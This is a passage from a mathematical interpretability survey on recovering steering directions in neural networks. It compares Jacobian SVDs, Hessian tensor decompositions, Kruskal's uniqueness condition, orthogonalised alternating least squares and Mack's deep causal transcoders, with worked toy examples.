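For the $2 \times 2$ example with strengths 5 and 0.5, an error of size 0.45 turns the singular vectors by at most about 6 degrees. The toy slice with $c = 0.1$ is far more sensitive to error because its singular values are close together, at about 1.05 and 0.95. An error of size 0.1 is as large as the gap between them, so the bound allows any rotation. Making the features more nearly perpendicular narrows the gap further.

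A real slice probably has many such near-ties. Every direction that the layers don't respond to has a strength of 1. If there are hundreds of these, their singular values cluster near 1, and the SVD's choice of individual vectors among them is nearly arbitrary. Robustness to noise doesn't help when the features overlap either, because the vector that the theorem shows to be stable is then $v_1 + v_2$, which is the wrong answer.

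### Image generators

The method's clearest successes come from images. Ramesh and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network turns a random vector of, say, 128 or 256 numbers into a picture. They computed the Jacobian of the whole generator at a single input vector. In a network trained on photographs of bedrooms, moving along the leading right singular vector rotated the camera while the contents of the room stayed the same. For one face, the first two directions changed the hair length and the direction the face was turned, the third shortened the fringe, and the next four changed the colour of the background or the hair.

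The singular vector of a given rank changed different features in different pictures. The leading vector changed the viewing angle for one face, and gender, hair length or hair colour for three others. Ramesh and colleagues therefore recomputed the singular vectors at every step as they moved away from the starting picture. This dependence on the picture is a problem for anyone who wants one set of directions that works for every input, though a single change of prompt may not alter a language model's Jacobian as much.

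They also trained GANs with a penalty that pushes the top $k$ singular vectors to line up with the first $k$ input coordinates, so that each coordinate would control one attribute across all pictures. On a dataset of simple white shapes with known attributes, this scored 92.3 out of 100 on a standard test of how well the coordinates separate the attributes. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in the data, scored 84.9, and the best competing neural network scored about 99. The largest $k$ they trained with was 32, and Mack credits the paper with about that many interpretable directions, but their list for that network names 19 coordinates. Some of these overlap. For example, three change hair colour and style together, and two open the mouth.

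*Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021) trains a generator so that its responses to different input coordinates are perpendicular. The penalty is the sum of the squared dot products between these responses. When every dot product is zero, $J^\top J$ is diagonal, so the coordinates themselves are right singular vectors. Someone studying a language model that has already been trained can't add this penalty and can only hope that the model's features are already close to perpendicular.

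### Weaker results on language models

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) developed a more elaborate version and tried it on several kinds of network. They recorded a layer's activations on a dataset, dropped directions with almost no variance, and rescaled the rest to equal variance. They then computed the Jacobian to the next layer at every data point, stacked these Jacobians into one tall matrix, and took its right singular vectors. Stacking, like concatenating the changes across prompts, keeps directions whose effect differs between inputs.

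This worked well on a small image classifier, where one direction in each layer carried nearly all the information about whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle. In the final layer, that direction alone separated the two groups with a score of 0.932 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.946 for the whole model. Setting the direction to its average value for the correct group raised the model's accuracy across all ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. Principal component analysis spread the same distinction over several directions.

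In GPT2-small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text. A random sample of the other directions was not particularly interpretable, and principal components looked about as hard to interpret. One of the more promising directions responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Ted Nugent" and "Tupperware", but also to text that didn't fit this description.

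The toy slice suggests one explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues were testing the hypothesis that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and if GPT2-small has many overlapping features, perpendicular directions would mix them. But their experiment differs from Mack's in other ways that could matter just as much. They dropped low-variance directions, which discards features that ordinary text never activates, and those are among the features Mack most wants to find. They also judged a direction by the text that activates it, whereas Mack adds the direction and reads what the model writes. A direction could steer a model well even if the text that activates it has no obvious theme.

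Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found more readable singular vectors by changing the derivative. Many of a transformer's nonlinear parts multiply the input by a factor that depends on the input. One common activation function is $x \cdot s(x)$, where $s$ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$, $s$ is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The ordinary derivative there is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 rather than the output. Treating $s$ as a constant makes the derivative 0.881, and multiplying that by 2 gives exactly 1.762. Golden treats these factors as constants throughout the model, including the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers. The result, the detached Jacobian, is one matrix per input token. Applying each matrix to its token's embedding and adding up the results reproduces the model's final vector with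 a relative error of about one in a million. The Golden Gate steering mentioned in the chronology used this variant of the Jacobian.

These matrices have very low rank, so a few singular vectors account for most of the computation on a given prompt. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading output directions correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "one". Many of the input directions correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", though others have no clear connection to the prompt.

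Unlike a DCT, the detached Jacobian accounts for the output at one exact input and doesn't give the effect of a small push. In the example above, raising $x$ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.0109, which matches the ordinary derivative, whereas the frozen version's prediction is 0.0088. Golden's result therefore shows that the model's computation on one prompt has a simple form, but not that the same directions would steer the model on other prompts.

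### Directions with labels, and directions without

The Jacobian lens uses first derivatives without an SVD. Gurnee and colleagues start from an output direction whose meaning they already know, the row $w$ of the unembedding matrix that gives a particular token its score. They then compute $\bar J^\top w$, where $\bar J$ is the lens's averaged Jacobian, which includes effects on later positions as well as the current one. To first order, $\bar J^\top w$ is the direction that raises the token's average score fastest per unit of push. *J-CoT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this computation as pulling the token's direction back through the Jacobian, and uses the resulting directions to carry information between steps of reasoning.

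A singular vector comes with no such label. The SVD chooses the input and output directions together, purely by strength, and a researcher has to find out afterwards what the pair does, usually by steering with it. The two kinds of direction are closely related, since

$$\bar J^\top w = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i \cdot w)\, v_i .$$

Each labelled direction is a weighted sum of the singular vectors of $\bar J$. In a model with 200,000 tokens and about 5,000 dimensions, the labelled directions cannot all be perpendicular.

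Labels can also supply the information that the Jacobian lacks. In the toy slice, $J^\top u_1 = v_1$ for any value of $c$, so somebody who already knew the output direction for refusal could recover the matching input direction exactly with one backward pass, even though the SVD would mix it with the French one. This requires the output directions to be perpendicular; otherwise, the result is $v_1 + (u_1 \cdot u_2)\,v_2$. It also requires knowing what to look for, which limits its use in a search for unexpected behaviours.

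How much a vocabulary of labels leaves out depends on the measure. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, combinations of at most 25 or so labelled directions typically account for less than a tenth of the variance in the residual stream, but they strongly affect what a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then replaced the vector for its choice with the vector for another item. They split these concept vectors into a part made of labelled directions, with about 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Replacing only the labelled part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced only the remainder. The experiment tested only the naming of a concept, not whether directions outside the vocabulary control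 other behaviours, such as refusal.

One can also take the unlabelled singular vectors of the lens's averaged matrix, as *An exploration of the J-lens*, an unfinished post from 2026, did on Gemma-4-31B. The result of any SVD of a Jacobian depends on how one measures the size of the output, and this caused a problem. With plain length in the final residual stream, a few directions seemed to dominate, but steering along them did very little. The model's last normalisation step shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others, so a large change in the coordinates it shrinks most hardly affects the token scores.

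Multiplying the second output of the $2 \times 2$ Jacobian by 30 changes the strengths from 5 and 0.5 to 5 and 15, so the weaker direction becomes the leading one. If the next layer divides that output by 30, the network as a whole behaves the same as before.

The post therefore ranks directions by their effect on the model's output probabilities. The resulting directions steered the model more visibly, but each still mixed several themes. At layer 30, the strongest combined British spelling with emotional, first-person language, and the next combined children's words such as "yummy" with adult ones such as "booze". Overlapping features would produce such mixtures, although the post suggests that British spelling and emotional narration may simply occur together in Victorian novels. Mack's DCTs measure the plain length of the change at the target layer, so a few coordinates with unusually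 large values could distort their rankings in the same way.

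## Decomposing the second derivative: the Hessian as a tensor

The toy slice with two overlapping features had the same Jacobian for every rotation angle $\varphi$, so no method could recover $v_1$ and $v_2$ from the Jacobian alone. The Hessian does not have this problem. The second derivative of $e^x - 1$ at zero is 1, so the Hessian tensor of the toy slice is

$$T = u_1 \otimes v_1 \otimes v_1 + u_2 \otimes v_2 \otimes v_2 .$$

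Replacing the four vectors with their rotated versions gives a tensor different from $T$ unless $\varphi = 0$. Its coefficient on $u_1 \otimes v_1 \otimes v_1$ is $\cos^3\varphi - \sin^3\varphi$ instead of 1. It also has a mixed term $u_1 \otimes v_1 \otimes v_2$, which $T$ lacks, with coefficient $\cos\varphi \sin\varphi\,(\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)$. At the 45 degrees that the SVD selects, these coefficients are 0 and 0.71.

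### What a quadratic DCT fits

In a quadratic DCT, each factor contributes $\alpha_\ell (v_\ell \cdot \theta)^2 u_\ell$. The Hessian of this term is $2\alpha_\ell\, u_\ell \otimes v_\ell \otimes v_\ell$, and all its other derivatives at zero vanish. If the strength absorbs the 2, fitting the network means minimising

$$\Big\| T - \sum_{\ell=1}^m \alpha_\ell\, u_\ell \otimes v_\ell \otimes v_\ell \Big\|^2 ,$$

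which is a CP decomposition of the Hessian. The scale $R$ drops out again, because doubling it just quadruples every strength.

Since $v \otimes v = (-v) \otimes (-v)$, the second-order term is the same for $v$ and $-v$, so the Hessian does not determine the sign of an input direction. The Jacobian can suggest which sign to use, since $u \cdot Jv$ is positive for one and negative for the other. This gives the right sign in the toy slice, but trying both is safer on a real model.

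### When the factors are unique

The standard condition for uniqueness comes from a 1977 theorem by Kruskal. *Decoupling Multivariate Polynomials Using First-Order Information* (Dreesen, Ishteva and Schoukens, 2014) states it using the Kruskal rank of a matrix, the largest $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. This can be much lower than the ordinary rank. For example, a matrix with two parallel columns has a Kruskal rank of at most 1, however high its ordinary rank is.

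Let $k_U$ and $k_V$ be the Kruskal ranks of the matrices whose columns are the output and input directions. For the Hessian, whose input directions appear twice, the decomposition into $m$ factors is unique, apart from the order of the factors and the scaling of the vectors, if

$$k_U + 2k_V \ge 2m + 2 .$$

The toy slice has $k_U = k_V = m = 2$, so both sides equal 6 and the condition holds for any $c$ between $-1$ and 1. The input directions don't have to be close to perpendicular.

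The Hessian in the background section fails the test because both of its factors write to the second output. We decomposed it using $2xy = \tfrac12(x+y)^2 - \tfrac12(x-y)^2$, but $2xy$ also equals $\tfrac12(2x + \tfrac{y}{2})^2 - \tfrac12(2x - \tfrac{y}{2})^2$, which has different input directions. When several factors share an output direction, their part of the tensor is a single matrix attached to that direction, so its decomposition is ambiguous in the same way a matrix's is.

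This could matter in practice, since Mack suspects that a real slice has many input directions writing to far fewer output directions. If two "this request is harmless" directions wrote to exactly the same output direction, the Hessian could not separate them. Third derivatives could, because the sum of $v_\ell \otimes v_\ell \otimes v_\ell$ over independent directions has a unique decomposition. This is an argument for the exponential DCT, which matches derivatives of every order.

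Unlike an SVD, a tensor decomposition can have more factors than the space has dimensions. For directions in general position in 4,096 dimensions, both Kruskal ranks are at most 4,096, and Kruskal's condition allows up to 6,143 factors. This condition is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. *A Robust Spectral Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (Hopkins, Schramm and Shi, 2022) notes that decompositions of third-order tensors in $d$ dimensions often remain unique with up to the order of $d^2$ factors, which would be about 17 million here.

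The factors can be hard to find even when they are unique. Tensor decomposition is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient algorithm that works for every tensor. Practical methods therefore assume more about the factors, for example that they overlap only slightly.

### Recovering the toy features by hand

When the factors are linearly independent and the tensor is exact, simultaneous diagonalisation recovers them with ordinary matrix algebra. The method dates from the 1970s and is often called Jennrich's algorithm.

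Choose a vector $a$ at the target layer, and let $M_a$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the single number $a \cdot \Delta(\theta)$. For the toy slice,

$$M_a = (a \cdot u_1)\, v_1 v_1^\top + (a \cdot u_2)\, v_2 v_2^\top .$$

One such matrix isn't enough to separate the directions. If $a = u_1 + u_2$, for example, $M_a$ equals $J^\top J$, whose eigenvectors are $v_1 + v_2$ and $v_1 - v_2$. A second vector $b$ gives a matrix with the same directions but different weights, and comparing the two matrices separates the directions.

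Let $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that $c = 0.6$. In practice $a$ and $b$ would be random, since the output directions are unknown, but $a = u_1 + u_2$ and $b = 2u_1 + u_2$ keep the numbers simple:

$$M_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_b = \begin{pmatrix} 2.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_b M_a^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

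The last matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 1, and its eigenvectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which are $v_1$ and $v_2$. To see why, let $V$ be the matrix with columns $v_1$ and $v_2$. Then $M_a = V D_a V^\top$ and $M_b = V D_b V^\top$ for diagonal matrices $D_a$ and $D_b$, so $M_b M_a^{-1} = V D_b D_a^{-1} V^{-1}$, and the columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors of this product.

The output directions follow easily. The vector $(0.8, -0.6)$ is perpendicular to $v_2$, so the second-order response to it lies entirely along $u_1$.

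The method is fragile on real data. Each eigenvalue is a ratio such as $(b \cdot u_1)/(a \cdot u_1)$, and among hundreds of factors some of these ratios will be nearly equal. A small error in the tensor can then mix the corresponding eigenvectors, just as a small error in a matrix can mix singular vectors in the SVD when their singular values are nearly equal. In *Guaranteed Tensor Decomposition via Orthogonalized Alternating Least Squares*, Sharan and Valiant (2017) describe the classical version as extremely unstable to perturbations. In their test on a tensor with 30 factors in 100 dimensions, a more recent version took about 30 minutes, while their own algorithm took less than 5 seconds.

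### Why gradient descent struggles

Mack rules out training the directions by stochastic gradient descent to minimize the fitting error instead because, he says, it works poorly even on synthetic tensors with exactly perpendicular factors. He cites *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015), which traces the difficulty to symmetry.

Any reordering of a correct set of factors is also correct, so 512 factors have $512!$ equally good solutions. These solutions are isolated points separated by saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. In matrix factorisation, by contrast, rotations continuously turn one equivalent solution into another, so there need not be saddle points between them.

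Training can stall if two factors start out identical, because they receive identical gradients and plain gradient descent never separates them. Random noise would eventually separate them, and Ge and colleagues use noise to prove that gradient descent can succeed with a different loss. Their loss is for fourth-order tensors with perpendicular factors, and its every local minimum is a correct decomposition. They prove that noisy gradient descent gets close to one in a polynomial number of steps. Gradient methods can therefore work for some tensors, but the choice of loss matters, and this guarantee does not cover a third-order Hessian with overlapping factors.

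### Alternating least squares

Alternating least squares (ALS) avoids small gradient steps altogether. It uses the fact that the fitted tensor is linear in each set of directions when the others are fixed. For a general third-order tensor, it keeps separate matrices $U$, $V$ and $V'$ for the three indices and repeats the following steps:

1. Fix $V$ and $V'$, and solve for the $U$ that minimises the squared error. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution.
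2. Fix $U$ and $V'$, and solve for $V$.
3. Fix $U$ and $V$, and solve for $V'$.
4. Rescale the directions to unit length.

Sharan and Valiant describe alternating least squares (ALS) as by far the most widely used method for tensor decomposition, even though it tends to get stuck in poor solutions. It does worst when a few factors are much stronger than the rest, because several estimates tend to move towards the same strong factor.

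The version with one factor, called the tensor power method, makes the problem easy to see. For a symmetric tensor with weights $w_i$ and directions $a_i$, it repeatedly replaces the current estimate $z$ with

$$z \leftarrow \sum_i w_i\, (z \cdot a_i)^2\, a_i$$

and rescales it. Suppose there are two perpendicular factors with weights 10 and 1. If $z$ has components $z_1$ and $z_2$ along them, the new components are $10z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$. The estimate moves towards the weaker factor only if $|z_2|$ is more than ten times $|z_1|$, which happens for about 6% of random starting points. Two estimates started at random would therefore both end up at the strong factor nearly 90% of the time. Squaring also makes the process very fast, so an estimate that starts on the wrong side has little chance of recovering.

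Adding more random starts helps less as the number of strong factors grows. Sharan and Valiant estimate that if half of the $k$ factors are $q$ times stronger than the one of interest, the number of starts needed to find it grows like $k$ raised to a power proportional to $q^2$.

Mack found that standard ALS often collapsed to a small number of uninteresting directions when he used it to train quadratic DCTs. He suggests that a few very strong factors in the Hessian may be the cause, though he did not measure their distribution.

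### Keeping the estimates apart

Sharan and Valiant fix this by making the estimates perpendicular at the start of each round, using the same subtraction as block power iteration. The first estimate stays the same.

Each round updates the directions after orthogonalising them, and these updates can move the directions back towards one another. The resulting estimates don't have to be perpendicular, so the orthogonalisation doesn't bring back the assumption that the features are perpendicular.

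The toy slice with $c = 0.1$ shows the effect. The leading singular vector of its Jacobian was 42 degrees from both features. Suppose the first estimate starts in the same plane, slightly closer to $v_1$, at an angle of 35 degrees. One round of Mack's version of the algorithm, described below, turns an estimate $\hat v$ into

$$(v_1 \cdot \hat v)^3\, v_1 + (v_2 \cdot \hat v)^3\, v_2 ,$$

rescaled to unit length. The angle to $v_1$ falls from 35 degrees to 25.6, 10.6, 1.3 and 0.1, and settles at 0.06. The second estimate starts each round perpendicular to the first, so it has almost no component along $v_1$, and the update sends it almost exactly to $v_2$. The final estimates have a dot product of about 0.1, as the true features do.

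The small remaining error arises because $v_1$ and $v_2$ overlap, so even at $v_1$ the cubic term adds a little of $v_2$. The error grows with the overlap, and when the overlap is large enough, the iteration merges the two directions (discussed in the section on convergence).

### What Sharan and Valiant prove

The theorem covers tensors of the form $\sum_i w_i\, a_i \otimes a_i \otimes a_i$, with the same factor $a_i$ in all three positions. Let $c_{\max}$ be the largest absolute dot product between two different factors, and $\gamma$ the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. If $\gamma c_{\max}$ is much smaller than $1/k^2$ for $k$ factors, the algorithm converges to all the true factors with high probability from a random start. It needs on the order of $k(\log k + \log\log d)$ rounds, and the squared error in each factor is at most a constant times $\gamma k \max(c_{\max}^2, 1/d^2)$.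 The proof also assumes that the algorithm periodically restarts the estimates not yet shown to converge, although Sharan and Valiant found this unnecessary in practice.

The condition is very strict for a language model. With 512 factors, $1/k^2$ is about $4 \times 10^{-6}$, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical dot product of 1/64. For random factors, the theorem requires $k$ to be much smaller than $d^{1/4}$, which is 8 when $d$ is 4,096. Mack says the guarantee holds when the number of factors is much smaller than $d$, but that condition matches a separate theorem about the tensor power method, which finds one factor at a time.

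In experiments on random tensors with 30 factors in 100 dimensions, the orthogonalised algorithm recovered every factor when there was no noise, even with very uneven weights. Standard ALS and the tensor power method performed poorly when the weights were uneven. With 5% noise on each entry, the orthogonalised algorithm missed the weakest factors if the weights were very uneven, because the noise was larger than those factors' contribution. Sharan and Valiant believe that the $d^{1/4}$ limit reflects a weakness in their proof, and these results support that view.

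They also tried tensors with more factors than dimensions. At most $d$ vectors can be mutually perpendicular, so they decomposed the tensor in stages, subtracting the factors already found before looking for more. The proof does not cover this procedure, but it recovered more factors than standard ALS.

Results on real language data were more mixed. Sharan and Valiant counted how often triples of the 10,000 most common words appeared close together in Wikipedia, and decomposed the resulting tensor into 100 factors to get a vector for each word. With a window of five words, the orthogonalised algorithm's vectors solved 45.9% of a mixed set of word analogies, compared with 37.5% for standard ALS. But vectors from an SVD of the simpler matrix of word pairs solved 54.3%, so a unique decomposition doesn't guarantee more useful directions. Word counts are very different from a slice's Hessian,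 though, so this is only weak evidence about which method will work better on a model.

### The symmetric algorithm, line by line

The general algorithm keeps separate estimates $V$ and $V'$ for the two input positions. Since the order of differentiation doesn't matter, the Hessian is symmetric in those positions. If $V$ and $V'$ start out equal, they receive the same updates and stay equal forever, so Mack keeps only one of them. Write $T(\cdot, v, v)$ for the output vector with entries $\sum_{jk} T_{ijk} v_j v_k$, and $T(u, v, \cdot)$ for the input vector with entries $\sum_{ij} T_{ijk} u_i v_j$. His version is then:

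1. Start with the approximate singular vectors of the Jacobian, from the shortcut with a random projection.
2. Make the input directions $\hat v_1, \dots, \hat v_m$ perpendicular, using a QR decomposition.
3. Replace each output direction $\hat u_\ell$ with $T(\cdot, \hat v_\ell, \hat v_\ell)$.
4. Replace each input direction $\hat v_\ell$ with $T(\hat u_\ell, \hat v_\ell, \cdot)$.
5. Rescale all the directions to unit length.
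6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the directions stop changing.
7. Solve for all the strengths together.

Steps 3 and 4 need no least-squares solver. The full least-squares solution includes a matrix that corrects for overlaps between factors. For two different factors, the correction depends on the product of their overlaps in the two sets of directions held fixed. At least one of those sets consists of the perpendicular input directions, so the product is zero. Step 3 therefore gives the exact solution, and step 4 gives it up to the lengths of the vectors, which step 5 resets. The output directions don't need to be perpendicular for this to hold, and Mack doesn't orthogonalise them. When he tried it, training was less stable and the directions were less interesting. He attributes this to many input directions sharing a few output directions, in which case making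 the output directions perpendicular would be a mistake.

The strengths have a closed form. With the directions fixed, the squared error is, up to a constant,

$$\alpha^\top K \alpha - 2\, b^\top \alpha, \qquad K_{\ell\ell'} = (\hat u_\ell \cdot \hat u_{\ell'})(\hat v_\ell \cdot \hat v_{\ell'})^2, \qquad b_\ell = T(\hat u_\ell, \hat v_\ell, \hat v_\ell),$$

so the best strengths are $\alpha = K^{-1} b$. The matrix $K$ corrects for overlaps. For example, suppose two factors have true strengths 3 and 1, their output directions have dot product 0.5, and their input directions have dot product 0.6. Each factor then adds $0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.18$ of its strength to the other's measurement, so $b = (3.18, 1.54)$. Solving the $2 \times 2$ system gives back 3 and 1. If two learned factors are identical, $K$ has no inverse, and only their combined strength is well defined.

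No proof covers this symmetric version. Sharan and Valiant's theorem assumes that each term of the tensor has the same direction in all three positions, rather than the form $u \otimes v \otimes v$, and that the algorithm starts from random directions rather than singular vectors. The third derivatives of a single weighted combination of outputs would have the assumed form, a sum of terms $v \otimes v \otimes v$, but the quadratic DCT doesn't use them. Mack adopted the shortcut because it took less computation and seemed to work well enough in early experiments.

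Sharan and Valiant also recommend first trying a hybrid that orthogonalises for a few rounds and then continues with standard ALS. This should suit overlapping features better, since the later rounds no longer push the estimates apart.

### Second derivatives without the tensor

Steps 3 and 4 use the Hessian only through its products with two vectors, and automatic differentiation can compute these directly. The first product is the second derivative of the slice along a line:

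$$T(\cdot, v, v) = \frac{d^2}{dx^2}\, \Delta(xv)\,\Big|_{x=0} .$$

Applying forward-mode differentiation twice gives this derivative. Mack estimates that doing so roughly doubles the number of sequential computations, so ten layers take about as long as twenty normally would.

To compute $T(u, v, \cdot)$, we first use forward-mode differentiation to get $J(\theta)v$, the slice's response to $v$ when the current intervention is $\theta$. We then take the dot product of $J(\theta)v$ with $u$ and use a backward pass to get the gradient of the result with respect to $\theta$. At $\theta = 0$, this gradient is $T(u, v, \cdot)$. The computation takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass through a wider version of the slice.

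Each round takes one product of each kind per factor, so 512 factors take 1,024 products per round and 10,240 over ten rounds. Building the full Hessian from such products would take about 8.4 million, one for each pair of input coordinates. The products within each step are independent, so a GPU can process many at once.

### Where second derivatives mislead

A network made only of linear maps and ReLUs is linear within each of many regions of its input space, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundaries between regions. The network's behaviour can still change greatly from one region to another, but a quadratic DCT would have no nonzero second derivatives to fit.

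Transformers avoid this extreme because attention and normalisation are smooth, and many models also use smooth activation functions. Even so, the curvature at zero push can be a poor guide to the effect of a large push. For example, suppose a neuron uses the activation $x \cdot s(x)$ from the previous section, where $s$ is the smooth switch, and its input is $-5$. Its output is about $-0.03$, so it is practically off. A push that raises the input to 5 turns the neuron on and raises its output by 5. But the first and second derivatives at $-5$ are about $-0.027$ and $-0.020$, so the quadratic approximation predicts that the output will fall by about 1.2.

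The Hessian is therefore most informative about neurons already near their threshold. A long enough steering vector also turns on neurons far from their threshold, and the Hessian at zero may miss the resulting effects or even predict the wrong sign for them. This may partly explain why exponential DCTs, trained with gradients at distance $R$, scored better than quadratic ones in Mack's tests, which a later section covers.

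### Stronger guarantees, at a price

Other algorithms have much better guarantees than orthogonalised ALS. *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that can recover about $d^{1.5}$ random factors from a third-order tensor, ignoring logarithmic terms. For a width of 4,096, that would be around 262,000 directions, 64 times the number of dimensions. The algorithm combines four copies of the tensor into a sixth-order tensor, from which it can extract single factors even when there are more factors than dimensions. It extracts some factors, sharpens them with the tensor power method, subtracts them and repeats.

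The running time grows roughly as $d^{6.05}$, which is about $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations at this width, before constant factors. Achieving this exponent requires matrix multiplication methods that are fast only in theory. The theorem also requires an exact tensor whose factors are random, independent and equally strong, and each factor must have the same direction in all three positions. A slice's Hessian meets none of these requirements exactly.

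The algorithm from Hopkins and colleagues handles noise far better. It tolerates any error below a certain size, even one chosen by an adversary, and doesn't assume that the factors are random. It works for nearly all sets of up to about $d^2$ factors, although under the simplest form of the guarantee it recovers only 99% of them. This robustness would be valuable for a slice, where the error $\varepsilon$ comes from multi-step computation and is unlikely to resemble random noise. However, the theorem applies to symmetric fourth-order tensors, which in a slice would come from the fourth derivatives of a weighted combination of outputs.

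| Method | Tensor that the theorem covers | Factors, up to constants and logarithms | At $d = 4{,}096$ | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous diagonalisation | Third-order, linearly independent factors | $d$ | 4,096 | None |
| Orthogonalised ALS (Sharan and Valiant) | Symmetric third-order, random factors | Below $d^{0.25}$ | Below 8 | None |
| Ding and colleagues | Symmetric third-order, random factors of equal strength | $d^{1.5}$ | 262,144 | None |
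| Hopkins and colleagues | Symmetric fourth-order, nearly any factors | $d^2$ | 16.8 million | Any error of limited size |

Mack treats the more demanding algorithms as evidence of what is possible with enough computation. He settles for fewer directions because a small set of prompts probably involves fewer than $d$ important features. This seems reasonable for finding steering vectors, but the mathematical case for tensor methods then rests largely on theorems about algorithms that nobody can run on a model of this size.

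### Jacobians at several points

Second derivatives measure how the Jacobian changes near zero. One can also compute the Jacobian at several points and compare them directly. Dreesen and colleagues developed this approach for a problem with nearly the same form as Mack's, namely rewriting a function of several variables as a sum of one-dimensional functions $f_\ell(v_\ell \cdot \theta)$, each multiplied by an output vector $u_\ell$. By the chain rule, the Jacobian at a point $\theta_k$ is

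$$J(\theta_k) = \sum_\ell f_\ell'(v_\ell \cdot \theta_k)\, u_\ell v_\ell^\top .$$

The directions are the same at every point, and only their weights change. Stacking the Jacobians from $N$ points gives a third-order tensor, and its CP decomposition returns the output directions, the input directions and the slopes $f_\ell'$ at each point.

With the toy slice and $c = 0.6$, one extra point is enough. Let $\theta_1 = 0.87 \times (0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $v_2$ and whose dot product with $v_1$ is about $\ln 2$. The weights on the two factors are 1 and 1 at zero, and 2 and 1 at $\theta_1$. The matrix $J(\theta_1)^\top (J(0)^\top)^{-1}$, which requires only first derivatives, is then the same $2 \times 2$ matrix as in simultaneous diagonalisation, with eigenvectors $v_1$ and $v_2$.

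This approach is attractive for a language model because the points can lie at the distance $R$ where steering happens, so it can detect a neuron that is off at zero and on at $R$. It would also work for a ReLU network, since the Jacobian differs between linear regions even though the Hessian is zero within each. It estimates the shape of each gate $f_\ell$ from its slopes, whereas a DCT assumes that all gates share one activation function.

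Kruskal's condition also applies here, with the matrix of slopes as the third set of vectors, so factors that share an output direction can remain ambiguous, as they do in the Hessian. Dreesen and colleagues suggest that the known structure of the slopes might loosen the condition, but leave the question open.

The computation looks manageable with Mack's trick of projecting the output to 32 dimensions. At 512 points this takes 16,384 backward passes, similar to the 10,240 products in ten rounds of the quadratic algorithm. Choosing the points could be harder. A random push of length 3 in 4,096 dimensions has a dot product of about 0.05 with any given input direction, so the slope of an exponential gate would change by only about 5%. The Jacobians would then be nearly identical, and small errors could be larger than the differences between them. Points along the leading singular vectors, or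 along directions from an earlier run, should work better.

Different prompts could serve the same purpose as different points, as long as they change the strengths of the factors but not their directions. Bushnaq and colleagues already stacked Jacobians from many data points, but they stacked them into a tall matrix, and its SVD still forces the input directions to be perpendicular. A CP decomposition of the same Jacobians would remove that constraint.

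Dreesen and colleagues tested their method on small polynomials with an exact solution. In one example with three inputs, three outputs and four internal functions, it recovered the original polynomials to within about one part in $10^{11}$. They left noise as an open question. *Weighted tensor decomposition for approximate decoupling of multivariate polynomials* (Hollander, Dreesen and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to functions that can only be decomposed approximately. A slice would need this extension because of $\varepsilon$. Mack's experiments on transformer slices did not include stacked Jacobians, so they don't show whether the method would find better steering vectors than decomposing the Hessian.

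## Learning hundreds of directions in parallel: orthogonalised gradient iteration

An exponential DCT uses the slice's actual output at distance $R$, whereas a quadratic DCT depends on the slice's curvature at zero. Mack's 2024 post, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, trains the exponential DCT with orthogonalised gradient iteration (OGI), which needs no second derivatives and updates all 512 directions at once. Mack recommends OGI as the default method for finding unexpected behaviours.

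### Summing the loss over every order

The DCT loss adds up the squared error in the derivatives at every order $k$, with weight $1/k!$. Every derivative of $e^x - 1$ at zero equals 1, so the fitted network's $k$-th derivative tensor is

$$\hat T^{(k)} = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, u_\ell \otimes v_\ell^{\otimes k},$$

where $v^{\otimes k}$ stands for $v \otimes \cdots \otimes v$ with $k$ copies. Expanding the square at order $k$ gives

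$$\big\|R^k T^{(k)}\big\|^2 \;-\; 2\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell R^k\, T^{(k)}(u_\ell, v_\ell, \dots, v_\ell) \;+\; \sum_{\ell,\ell'} \alpha_\ell \alpha_{\ell'}\,(u_\ell \cdot u_{\ell'})(v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell'})^k .$$

In the middle term, $T^{(k)}(u, v, \dots, v)$ is a single number, the $k$-th derivative of $u \cdot \Delta(xv)$ with respect to $x$ at $x = 0$. The last term follows from the fact that the dot product of two rank-one tensors is the product of the dot products of their vectors.

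Multiplying by $1/k!$ and summing over $k$ produces two familiar series:

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{R^k}{k!}\, T^{(k)}(u, v, \dots, v) = u \cdot \Delta(Rv) = u \cdot \Delta_R(v), \qquad \sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{(v \cdot v')^k}{k!} = e^{v \cdot v'} - 1 .$$

The first is the Taylor series of $u \cdot \Delta$ along $v$, which has no constant term because $\Delta(0) = 0$. The whole loss is therefore

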